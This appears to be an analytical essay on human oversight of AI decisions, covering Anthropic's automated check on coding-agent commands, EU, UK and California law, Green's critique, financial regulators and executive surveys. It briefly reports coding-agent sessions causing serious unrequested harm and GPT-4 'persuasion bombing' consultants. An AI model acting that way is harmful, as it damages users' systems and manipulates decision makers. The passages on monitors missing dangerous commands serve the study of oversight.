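In August 2026, Anthropic took most approvals away from many Claude Code users by making "auto mode" their default. A separate AI check examines each action, lets safe ones proceed and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. The company's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) argues that approving every command becomes the bottleneck once agents work for hours or several run at once.

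The strongest evidence for this change comes from the experiment with the 1,053 testers. The automated check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, and missed 116. The testers caught six of those 116. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the total from 937 to 943, but it would have interrupted people all day. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, and it compared its check with ordinary prompts, not with the more informative ones that Hossain and colleagues tested.

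An accounts department could use the same division of labour, although those results are about dangerous commands and an unwanted invoice for chairs does not look dangerous. Microsoft already requires its agent to refer new suppliers and unusual account assignments to a person. Before approving a new supplier, companies usually telephone its finance department, a check that does not depend on what the agent displays.

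Suppose the company sends the supervisor only 40 of the day's 500 invoices, chosen because they are large, unusual or from new suppliers. He could spend six minutes on each and finish in four hours. Re-entering a random 20 of the others at the same pace would take two more hours. The remaining 440 would go through after automated checks, including a comparison with the purchase orders. He would be in the loop for the important cases and over the loop for the rest. This is probably better than being on the loop and watching all 500, since people are bad at watching for rare events.

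Some errors would still get through. A weekly sample of 100 invoices would almost certainly reveal a fault that affected one draft in 20, but would take about ten weeks on average to find a fault that affected one in 1,000. Whoever chose the rules would be responsible for accepting that risk. Responsibility would be clearer than under the old arrangement, in which a clerk's name appeared beside 500 invoices he had no time to read.

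A company can reasonably accept the risk of a few mistaken payments, because it bears most of the loss and also gets the savings. The same arrangement would be harder to justify for an agent that stops people's welfare benefits, because claimants would suffer from its mistakes without sharing the agency's savings. A person should still examine every welfare case before the benefits stop, and should have few enough cases a day to read each file properly.

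## Laws that require human oversight

The law often requires a person to take part in decisions about somebody's job, loan or benefits. The EU, the UK and California all have such rules. They specify what the reviewer must know and be able to do, but none limits how many mistakes the reviewer may miss. The ethical question is whether these rules protect the people the decisions are about, or mainly the organisations that make them.

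### When a score is already the decision

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, people can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

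The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could pay somebody to approve everything and say that the process was no longer solely automated. Europe's data protection authorities tried to close it in guidelines. According to *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), the guidelines count a person's involvement as meaningful only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision, and anything less is a "token gesture".

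The EU's highest court first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

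In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score was itself a decision. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so the score played "a determining role". The judges reasoned that treating only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the lender usually could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which knew how it was calculated, would not count as having made a decision. They also held that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

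Corrêa and colleagues read the ruling as stressing that human involvement must be significant and able to influence the outcome. That probably goes further than the judges did, because they placed the decision before the lender's staff became involved. The judges did not ask what the staff did with the score, and a lender whose staff studied every file and nearly always agreed with SCHUFA would have produced the same pattern of refusals.

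This matters for generative AI because many organisations buy their tools from suppliers. If a supplier sold draft refusals that employers almost always sent out unchanged, its position would look much like SCHUFA's. When an organisation runs the model itself, there is no legal gap between two companies for a court to close, and the court might simply ask whether the reviewer's approval was token.

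### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has more detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public administration among the areas these duties cover. Article 14 mainly requires developers to design the systems so that people can oversee them, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

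Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

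Being aware of automation bias is a modest requirement. A warning led people to check more thoroughly in the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, but one did not stop an AI's bias from influencing the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

Corrêa and colleagues identify two larger gaps. The Act does not require an organisation to give reviewers enough time, although lack of time is one of the main reasons oversight becomes symbolic. It also lets the builder choose the technical safeguards, even though only the organisation that uses the system knows how its staff work. For example, a hospital might want doctors to record their own view before they see the AI's, but it cannot arrange this if the software always displays the AI's answer first. Corrêa and colleagues want the builder and the organisation to plan oversight together before the system goes into use. They worry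 that individual reviewers, whom they call "the last and weakest link", will otherwise carry the burden.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has explained who the human should be or how anyone will enforce the requirement. The first complaint is a little unfair, since Article 26 requires the organisation to choose the person and lists the qualities they need. The second is harder to answer because nobody has settled how to test whether a reviewer is good at the job.

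### The UK and California

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*). Under the old law, guidance from the ICO, the data protection regulator, treated a decision as solely automated only if it had no human involvement at all (*Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the test to no "meaningful" human involvement. Having a clerk click "approve" without reading therefore does not exempt an organisation from the rules, and it may not have done so under the old law either.

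The 2025 Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, although ministers can make regulations about it. In earlier guidance on AI, the ICO said that reviewers must take an active part, weigh the AI's recommendation against other information, and have the authority and competence to reject it. It also warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they really assessed its output.

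At the same time, the Act made automation easier. An organisation in the UK can now let a machine make most significant decisions alone, as long as the organisation tells the person affected about the decision and lets her respond, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete test of human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about work, housing, credit and healthcare. A tool falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret and use its output, analyses that output and any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must notify people before it uses the tool and,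 in general, let them opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 2027 to comply.

| | GDPR | EU AI Act | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes, in guidelines | Yes, with training | Yes, in guidance | Must know how to use the output |
| Authority to change the result | Yes, in guidelines | Yes | Yes, in guidance | Yes |
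| Enough time | Not stated | Not stated | No set minimum | Not stated |
| Information | All relevant data, in guidelines | Must be able to interpret the output | Output and other factors, in guidance | Output and other relevant information |
| Proof that oversight works | Must show compliance, not results | Must be effective, but no set test | Must show real assessment, not results | None |

### One manager and 200 refusals a day

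A manager at a large employer might approve 200 rejection letters a day, each drafted by a language model that has read the job application. If she worked for eight hours without a break, she would have 144 seconds for each one.

One of the letters rejects an applicant on the grounds that she has never managed a budget. The third page of her CV mentions that she kept a charity's accounts for six years. The manager can catch the mistake only by reading that far. She might do this in 144 seconds for one applicant, but she is unlikely to do it 200 times a day.

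If she reads only the letters, she fails California's test, because she has not analysed the other relevant information. She would probably also fall short of the European guidelines and the British guidance, under which reviewers should look beyond the AI's recommendation. None of these rules specifies how long a review should take, but a reviewer without time to open the CVs cannot consider their contents.

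The employer looks better placed under the AI Act, because it can point to the manager's experience, her training certificate and a button that lets her reject any draft. A regulator could reply that the "necessary support" in Article 26 includes a manageable workload. That reading is sensible, but the employer could dispute it, and an explicit rule on review time would have been clearer.

Now suppose she opens every CV but only skims it. She probably passes all four tests, even if she misses the charity's accounts every time. An employer that wants to know whether she protects applicants needs different evidence, such as how many bad refusals she corrects.

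Failing to provide real human review does not always make an employer's refusals unlawful, even under the GDPR. The European guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applicants may need to shortlist them automatically, and an employer that refuses 200 applicants a day refuses about 50,000 a year. But an employer that automates its refusals must tell applicants about the automation, give them meaningful information about its logic and offer them a human review. California and the UK also attach duties to automated decisions. An employer can therefore evade these duties by presenting a token review as a real one, and applicants would find it very hard to prove otherwise.

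### The case for a right to a human decision

People who defend a right to a human decision usually begin with individual justice, the idea that somebody should judge each case on its own merits. The SCHUFA ruling describes credit scoring as putting a person in a group with similar characteristics and predicting that she will behave as they did. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who asks a failing student what is wrong and learns that he has an undiagnosed disability or looks after his siblings. A system that had only his marks would have failed him without learning this.

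This argument was stronger before language models. A credit score cannot account for a reason its designers did not anticipate, but a language model can read a student's letter about his siblings and could even ask him whether anything was wrong. It may handle some unusual cases better than a tired official who has 144 seconds.

The strongest case for human oversight therefore rests more on answerability than on flexibility. A person who refuses an application could have chosen not to, and she can be made to explain why she did. In the humanities case, lawyers questioned Fox under oath about why he thought a documentary was DEI, and his answers helped the court to decide. Nobody could have put ChatGPT under oath or made it regret a bad answer. Someone about to lose her home or her benefits has good reason to want a decision from somebody who owes her an explanation and will have to live with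 having made it.

On this view, the right holds whether or not humans are more accurate. Courts still hold hearings for defendants whose convictions are easy to predict. A hearing lets the defendant speak to the people who will decide what happens to her, and this matters even if they were always going to convict.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against such a right. Human decision makers can also be biased and opaque, and he thinks people may have a better claim to a well-calibrated machine decision. His objection is strong when the machine is clearly more accurate, since a right to a human decision does little for an applicant whom the machine would have accepted but the human rejects. Keeping people answerable for decisions also costs others money if the employer passes on the expense of extra reviewers.

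The objection is much weaker against a right that people can choose to use. If ten of the 200 applicants asked for a human decision, the manager could spend 48 minutes on each, enough to read the whole application and phone the applicant. The other 190 would get a fast answer. The GDPR and the new British law already give people a similar right to ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

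Many people who have been treated unfairly will not use a right to a human decision on request, either because they do not know that a machine was involved or because they have given up. For the right to be effective, the employer would have to tell applicants about the automation and give them enough of the reasons to spot a mistake, and the manager would have to decide from the application itself, not from the model's letter. Under these conditions, the right is easier to defend than compulsory review of every case, because the people who use it get a person who has time to listen.

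### Green's case against relying on reviewers

The best-known criticism of human oversight rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and found two problems. First, the evidence suggested that people could not oversee algorithms as the policies expected. They deferred to bad recommendations, overruled good ones and could not reliably tell the two apart.

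Green's second objection is that these policies make flawed tools seem legitimate. An agency that wants a controversial algorithm can answer criticism by promising that a human will make the final decision, instead of showing that the algorithm is good enough to use. The Home Office, for example, responded to the legal opinion about its asylum tools by saying that AI "will not decide asylum claims".

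Such rules also shift the blame to front-line staff, who become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The manager with 200 refusals a day did not choose the model, write its instructions or set her own workload. But if a rejected applicant complains, she will be on record as having approved the letter. Her employer can then retrain or replace her and keep the system as it is.

Green proposes moving from human oversight to what he calls institutional oversight. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that kind of decision at all. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would need evidence that they could do the job. The public could then examine the agency's case, and the agency would need democratic approval before going ahead.

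The manager's employer is not a government agency, so a regulator or the employees' representatives might have to stand in for the public. But the employer could easily collect the evidence by running the model on old applications and asking managers to review the drafts at the real pace of 200 a day. It could then compare their decisions with those of experienced recruiters who had plenty of time and never saw the drafts. If the managers missed most of the bad refusals, the employer would have to reduce the workload, improve the model or admit that the review was not a safeguard.

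Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies and some private companies will have to assess how a high-risk system may affect people's rights before they use it. The assessment must describe the arrangements for human oversight but need not include evidence that they work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* explains why requiring such evidence is difficult. Regulators can use checklists, which are cheap but may lead them to approve oversight that does not work, or they can demand experiments, which are more informative but expensive and have to fit each setting.

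### Replies to Green

Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, thinks that Green goes too far. He cites a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which people using an algorithm at work overruled many of its mistaken recommendations. In his own experiment with Biermann and Horton, explaining a biased algorithm helped more people recognise its bias but did not improve their decisions on average, while feedback on past decisions improved both recognition and decisions. Walter concludes that oversight works in some settings but not in others, so lawmakers should require a test for each high-risk use.

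Green would allow human oversight where evidence supported it, though Walter presents Green as wanting to abandon it altogether. The two largely agree, and Walter even proposes that the law limit or ban human oversight where tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes things worse. He was writing about a draft of the AI Act, and the final version includes neither the tests nor the ban.

The simplest test Walter suggests compares what happened under human oversight with what would have happened without it. Suppose the manager sees 4,000 drafted refusals in a month and changes 80 of them to interviews. Experienced recruiters reassess those 80 applications and find that 50 of her changes were right and 30 were wrong. They also reassess a random 400 of the 3,920 refusals she approved and find 20 people who should have had an interview, which suggests that she missed about 196. She would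 then have caught only about a fifth of the model's mistakes, and her month of reviewing would have produced a net gain of 20 correct decisions.

An employer with these figures might conclude that the manager should spend her time differently. Without them, it could have cited her 80 changes as proof that its safeguard worked.

Another reply to Green is that his standard is harder on algorithms than on people. Nobody asked the employer to prove that its recruiters chose well before it let them reject applicants, and keeping a bad human process while officials examine a better tool also harms people. This is a reason to compare the tool with the existing process rather than with perfection, but the comparison is still needed, particularly since a single model may make the same mistake with thousands of applicants.

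Evidence from before launch can also go out of date. A manager who is fresh and knows she is in a test will probably check more carefully than she does six months later. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Suppliers often update their models too, so the employer would have to repeat the test, perhaps every few months and whenever the model changed.

An institution's committee may also rubber-stamp a tool if it has a long report to read and a deadline to meet, much as the manager rubber-stamps a letter. Publishing the evidence would help because outsiders could then find what the committee missed, as campaigners did when they obtained the Home Office's figures on its failed summaries.

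Corrêa and colleagues accept much of the criticism but still think human oversight is preferable as an extra safeguard. Their position is reasonable when the safeguard does some good and nobody treats it as sufficient. It is less convincing when reviewers make decisions worse, as some of the doctors did, or when an organisation uses their presence to avoid fixing the tool. Institutional oversight is also limited, because it deals with how a tool performs overall and gives an applicant no way to challenge her own rejection. She needs a right to contest it whether or not the employer has tested its managers properly.

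### Financial regulators and overall accountability

Some financial regulators moved closer to Green's position in 2026, though for more practical reasons. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports a warning that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage generative AI's risks. Officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, suggested that overall accountability matters more. On this view, a bank should make someone responsible for the whole process in which it uses AI, as it would for any other process.

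Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central bankers' conference in June that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every action of an AI agent (Seers, 2026). She worried that agents reacting to the same event in the same way could make a market panic worse. A reviewer who approved one trade at a time would be unlikely to notice this, just as a recruiter cannot see discrimination in a single file. The Bank is considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market.

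Financial firms had made similar complaints at meetings with the Bank of England in late 2025. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that firms said AI agents were putting the idea of a human in the loop under strain, and that several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. Their view deserves some suspicion because they would save money if regulators required fewer reviewers, but the time pressure they describe is real.

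In its June draft guidance for financial institutions, the FSB still listed human approval of every decision as suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as for health insurance claims. It also said banks should check the reviewers, for instance by investigating staff who always approve an agent's recommendations, and reward reviewers for the quality of their oversight. These measures come closer to Green's demand for evidence than the four laws do, although the FSB's guidance is not binding.

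The final version, published in October, calls for more human oversight than the draft did. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and wants firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the report gives boards and senior managers a key role in setting a firm's approach to AI.

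Holding senior managers responsible is fairer than holding a reviewer responsible, because the managers choose the tool and set each reviewer's caseload. It also gives them a reason to find out whether the reviewers catch errors. But accountability for a whole process can become vague if it only means having a name on a chart. It needs consequences, such as a fine or the loss of a bonus for a manager who ignored evidence that the reviews were not working.

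Breeden's argument also applies better to trading than to lending or hiring. A bank may be able to judge its trading agents by their combined effect on the market, but a customer wrongly refused a loan will want the bank to correct her own case. For such cases, the FSB's draft lists a way for customers to appeal against loan refusals as a form of human oversight.

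## What decision makers say about the risks

The law lets organisations decide how closely their reviewers check an AI's work, so a rejected applicant often has to rely on the organisation's assurance that a person looked at her case. The ethical question is how much weight that assurance should carry.

In surveys, managers and executives often say that they check AI's work. But most of the surveys' sponsors sell AI or advice about it, and respondents may overstate how much they check.

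### A survey that questioned nobody

*Ethical Considerations of Generative AI* (Parra Bautista, Theran and Aló, 2024) is a literature survey about decision makers in the loop and includes no interviews or questionnaires of its own. In the only opinion poll it describes in any detail, machine-learning researchers were asked about the chance of human extinction.

They ask questions about generated images, video and text. On images, they ask whether generative AI could help those in power in poor democracies stay there longer, and how anyone can trust it when it may affect decisions such as spending on state-owned companies. The second question draws on research from South Africa, where graphs in the annual reports of state-owned bodies overstated trends more often than they understated them. On video, they ask whether AI will make it easier to market things people do not need, and whether it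 can save radiologists time without endangering patients. On text, they ask whether language models can mimic human behaviour as well as human replies, and how people who label data can earn $1 an hour in Kenya and $25 or more in the United States.

Only some of these questions concern a human in the loop, and Parra Bautista and colleagues leave them all open. They say that people who use a generated image in a decision should understand how the system made it and what its limits are, but they do not explain how a finance official looking at a chart would gain that understanding, or what she should do without it. She would probably do better to check the chart against the figures behind it.

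### Who asked, and whom

Several companies have surveyed decision makers. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reported the newest survey, by SAS, in September. The others are Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), Deloitte's 2026 Global Human Capital Trends, a poll of chief executives that Dataiku ran with the Harris Poll, and an SAP survey that Lazarus (2025) described for Fortune in *CEOs are turning to AI for business advice*.

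| Sponsor and what it sells | Who answered | What they said about relying on AI |
|---|---|---|
| SAS, software | 2,699 decision makers in 28 countries, April 2026 | 66% trust AI agents, and about three-quarters trust generative AI |
| Capgemini, consulting | 500 executives in 16 countries, August–September 2025 | 1% follow the AI when it contradicts them |
| Dataiku, AI software | 900 chief executives worldwide, published 2026 | 4% never ask for a justification of AI's recommendations |
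| Deloitte, consulting | More than 9,000 business and human resources leaders in 89 countries, published 2026 | 60% of executives regularly use AI to support decisions |
| SAP, software | Executives, number not given, published March 2025 | 44% defer to AI's reasoning over their own |

Research firms worked on at least three of these surveys, which probably improved the samples. But a sponsor can still choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicise, and the results tend to suit what it sells. For example, SAS and Dataiku, which sell software for managing AI, both found that executives want AI they can explain and govern.

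SAS also found that 62 per cent of organisations with strong practices for trustworthy AI reported high returns on their AI projects, compared with 4 per cent of those without, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms with trusted AI practices report stronger returns, study finds* (2026). Good governance may well improve returns, but executives whose projects succeeded may also describe their governance more generously.

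### How much they say they check

Nearly 80 per cent of SAS's respondents said that their organisation overrides more than a tenth of its AI agents' decisions, and nearly a third put the figure above 30 per cent, according to IT-Online's *For insurers, AI value depends on trust, transparency* (2026). By contrast, users of Anthropic's coding agent approve more than 90 per cent of its requests. Both figures could be right, because the tasks are different. But Anthropic counted clicks, while SAS asked people to estimate a rate for a whole organisation, which few of them could know without a log.

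Even an accurate override rate would not show that people catch errors, because they can override an AI without finding a mistake. The most common reason for overriding, given by 34.5 per cent, was that the AI had not explained its decision. That may be prudent, but Cyprus Mail adds that people rejected unexplained decisions whether or not they thought the output was correct.

Suppose an agent is right in 90 of 100 cases and people override 30 of its decisions. At most 10 of those overrides can correct an error, so at least 20 must reject a right answer. If the agent is right in only 70 cases, all 30 overrides could be corrections. SAS's chief technology officer says that the best agents can be wrong more than a quarter of the time on complex tasks. A high override rate might therefore reflect good judgement, but we cannot tell from the survey whether it does.

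A further 40 per cent of respondents cited bias, factual errors or safety as their reason, including 8 per cent who cited safety. An insurance adviser at SAS told IT-Online that, because insurers make so many decisions every day, this 8 per cent means a very large number of potentially unsafe actions. The adviser misread the figure, which is the share of respondents who cited safety, not the share of AI decisions that were unsafe.

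Dataiku reads its own results generously too. It concludes that scrutiny is nearly universal because only 4 per cent of chief executives never ask for a justification of AI's recommendations, but the other 96 per cent would include anyone who asked just once last year. Dataiku also reports that 51 per cent keep humans in the loop for business-critical decisions, while 34 per cent have AI recommend and humans approve. It is unclear from Dataiku's account whether these were alternative answers to one question or answers to separate questions. If they were alternatives, 85 per cent have some kind of human step, but if they were separate, about half of the chief executives did not claim to keep a human in the loop even for their most important decisions.

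The company argues that manual checking cannot keep up and that the answer is better governance software. But the chief executives it surveyed said that AI influenced an average of up to 40 business decisions a year, which is less than one a week. At that rate, a chief executive could spend an afternoon checking each decision.

The survey findings from Capgemini and SAP differ most sharply. Capgemini asked executives what they tend to do when AI contradicts their judgement, and only 1 per cent said they follow the AI. Lazarus reports that 44 per cent of executives in SAP's survey defer to AI's reasoning over their own insights, and 38 per cent trust it to make business decisions for them.

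The executives may differ less than these numbers suggest. Capgemini offered four other answers: 39 per cent said they share their reasoning with the AI and work towards a better decision together, 27 per cent discuss its recommendation with their team, 17 per cent have it redo the analysis, and 16 per cent override it. An executive who argues with a chatbot and comes round to its view would probably tell Capgemini that she had collaborated with it, but might truthfully tell SAP that she had deferred to it.

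Capgemini groups the 39 per cent and the 17 per cent together as people who collaborate with AI, and presents this as a good sign. But roughly the same habits led GPT-4 to "persuasion bomb" the consultants, in research that Capgemini mentions in the same document. The 27 per cent who take the disagreement to their colleagues are in a better position, unless those colleagues have all asked the same chatbot.

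### Which risks they put first

Capgemini got very different rankings when it asked executives about their top concerns and when it asked them to rank the top three risks of using AI for strategic decisions.

| Risk | Top concerns | Top three risks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal trouble | 71% (1st of 10) | 13% (9th of 10) |
| Difficulty explaining or justifying the result | 69% (2nd) | 38% (4th) |
| Bad AI output leading to a wrong decision | 30% (9th) | 53% (1st) |

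The wording explains some of this. The first list combined legal and security risks, while the second listed them separately. Executives may also read "Risk of making wrong decisions based on AI" as an admission of poor judgement, while "poor quality, biased, or hallucinated output" attributes the fault to the AI. A journalist could use the same survey to report that executives worry most about legal risks or that they worry most about errors.

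Neither list had an option for harm to the people affected by a decision, although biased output and breaches of privacy come close. This is partly because Capgemini was asking about strategy, such as mergers and new markets. But respondents can only choose concerns that a survey's writers thought to include. *Businesses Seek to Balance AI Innovation and Ethics, According to Deloitte* (Crouse, 2024) reports an older Deloitte poll in which 100 American executives chose among ethical priorities for AI. The most popular, at 62 per cent, was balancing innovation with regulation, which many people would regard as a business problem. Fewer chose reducing bias (52 per cent) or making sure that systems work reliably (47 per cent).

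*Environment Scan of Generative AI Infrastructure for Clinical and Translational Science* (Idnay, Xu and colleagues, 2024) has complete survey answers from leaders at 36 American medical research centres. Asked to rank six ethical considerations, the leaders put bias and fairness first, with an average rank of 2.31, and patient privacy second, with 2.36. The gap is so small that one respondent moving bias down two places would have closed it. Their order sounds more ethical than that of Capgemini's executives. This may be because they care more about patients than those executives care about customers, or because the question asked only about ethics. The ranking doesn't show whether they would have put bias above the risk of a lawsuit.

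About 36 per cent of the decision makers said that an ethicist took part in decisions about generative AI and 28 per cent mentioned an ethics committee, while 19 per cent had neither. Senior leaders took part in these decisions at 94 per cent of the centres. The centres without a formal committee on generative AI involved no patients or community representatives.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 303 people who work in product management and interviewed 25 product managers, who coordinate what goes into a software product and when it ships. When asked about the challenges of using generative AI responsibly, 77 per cent of those surveyed said it was unclear what responsibility looks like. One interviewee said that many people "don't even know how to conceptualize risk". If that is common, a confident ranking of risks from the same companies may not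 mean much.

### Who they think should answer for errors

Executives mostly accept responsibility in principle. Simon Rost, chief marketing officer of GE Healthcare, told Capgemini that a responsible human leader must make the final call, and that keeping a human in the loop "isn't about control – it's about accountability". This is reasonable for a senior executive, who already has control, but it would be unfair to a junior reviewer, who could end up in Elish's moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

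Only 34 per cent of the executives Capgemini surveyed said their organisation has clear rules on governance and accountability for AI, and just 18 per cent put a lack of accountability among their top three risks.

People further down the organisation tend to think that somebody else is responsible. Earlier research described product managers as gatekeepers, because engineers and ethicists saw them as the ones who decide whether a product goes ahead. The product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as guardrails, who uphold standards that more senior people have set. Some, especially at large companies, assumed that another team had dealt with the ethics. One said he was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

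Engineers look to product managers to take responsibility for the risks, and product managers look to their own bosses. Responsibility may be unclear at the top too, since Dataiku describes a gap between the chief executives who own their companies' AI strategy and the chief information officers who make most of the decisions. This is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, in which so many people are involved that it is hard to hold any one of them accountable. Everyone involved can be sincere, as when a product manager really believes that the compliance team has checked the risks.

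Smith and colleagues also asked about eight precautions. The most common was protecting private data, which 47 per cent of respondents had done. A quarter had audited their AI tools, 14 per cent had tested them by trying to make them misbehave, and a fifth had taken no precautions.

People took each of these precautions more often if their leaders had expressed a commitment to responsible AI, or if their company had principles or a policy on it. The difference was largest for policies. People at companies with a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of having tried to make their tools misbehave. Smith and colleagues describe this as making the practice up to fourteen times more likely, but that treats odds as probabilities. If 4 per cent of people without a policy did such tests, 14 times the odds would make people with one roughly nine times as likely to do them. Only about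 43 respondents had done any such testing, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

The survey does not prove that policies cause precautions. A company that worries about AI may both write a policy and pay for tests, and each respondent reported on both. But the interviews make a causal link plausible. One manager said that promotions and rewards are "very tied to shipping stuff", so anyone who delays a product for an audit hurts their own chances of being rewarded. Clear incentives for responsible use were associated with more audits and more testing for bias, but not significantly with protecting private data, which a person can do alone without delaying anything.

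This study is not entirely independent of the industry, because Google funded it and a large Californian technology company circulated the invitation to interviews. Its results are still much less flattering than the software companies' own. They also suggest that telling product managers they are responsible will achieve little unless their bosses reward them for acting on that responsibility.

### From in the loop to on the loop

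Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* in March and April 2026, from fields including banking, defence, car safety and government. Nearly all agreed that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop, with people doing less checking.

A consultant on underwater vehicles for energy companies gave the most careful version of this view. He thinks humans must be in the loop at the start, and that a company can "incrementally release the human" as it trains the system and gains confidence in it. He had once seen engineers give a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. It went off course and triggered its own emergency stop.

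Others feel pressure to move to on the loop whether or not they have that confidence. Bosch and colleagues found that the work of checking AI output is growing faster than people's capacity to do it, especially at companies that provide software services. An interviewee who works on planning airline crews described the difficulty as "8 out of 10 correct", meaning that most outputs are right but nobody knows which ones are wrong. Moving to on the loop does not solve this, because the person monitoring the system does not know either.

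It therefore matters why an organisation stops approving each output. It has good reason to stop if it has measured its system's errors and found them rare and easy to reverse. A shortage of reviewers is a good reason to use less AI or hire more people, and an organisation that stops approving outputs because of one should not present the change as a sign of trust.

Rules require some organisations to keep a human in the loop. An engineering lead at a retail bank said his employer requires one for every AI system. An architect of defence surveillance systems said national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, but he expected the law to change quickly if a war began. If he is right, humans would be taken out of the loop when the most lives depended on the decisions.

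Bosch and colleagues did only eighteen interviews and chose people for their variety and experience, so the interviews cannot show how common any of these opinions is. But they do let people explain their reasoning, and the consultant's account of when to take the human out of the loop is more useful than knowing what percentage of executives trust AI.

### Why saying you check is weak evidence that you do

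People like to give survey answers that make them look good. Chief executives may exaggerate their caution about AI because admitting that they never question it would sound negligent. In some companies, distrusting AI might sound out of date, so executives there could exaggerate their trust instead. The direction of the bias could therefore differ between surveys.

SAS's survey from the previous year suggests that stated trust can follow fashion. In *Trust in GenAI surges globally despite gaps in AI safeguards*, 48 per cent of respondents reported "complete trust" in generative AI, compared with 18 per cent for traditional AI, which has a much longer record. 26 per cent had complete trust in "quantum AI", but they cannot have had much experience of checking it, because the technology needed for most of its uses did not fully exist yet.

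Executives also vary in how open they are about using AI. Dataiku found that 94 per cent would be comfortable telling their board that AI had influenced a strategic recommendation, whereas Capgemini cites an SAP study in which 54 per cent of top executives admitted hiding their use of AI. Dataiku's question was hypothetical, so those who said they would be comfortable may not have told anybody. People who hide their AI use at work may be more candid in an anonymous survey, but not necessarily.

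Vague questions make it easy to give a flattering answer without lying. A bank can truthfully say "We keep humans in the loop" whether an analyst reworks every refusal from the original file or a clerk clicks "approve" 300 times a day. The word "regularly" is nearly as vague in Deloitte's finding that 60 per cent of executives regularly use AI to support decisions, though it suggests a settled habit. Capgemini got a similar total, 59 per cent, but defined its terms: 17 per cent used AI as standard practice at several stages of their strategic decisions, and the other 42 per cent used it only for isolated decisions.

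Even honest answers to precise questions can be wrong, because people are poor judges of how much they rely on AI. The Home Office's caseworkers did not think that AI summaries had influenced their decisions, and Shaw and Nave's participants were about as confident when the chatbot had misled them as when it had helped. An executive may sincerely believe that she scrutinises everything an AI tells her, because she remembers the two times she overruled it but is unaware of the mistakes she missed.

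Unflattering answers are more believable because few people would invent them. A fifth of Smith's respondents said they took no precautions, and executives surveyed by Capgemini said only a quarter of their organisations have systems to validate, explain and review what AI produces. Both findings are probably true, though the real position may be worse.

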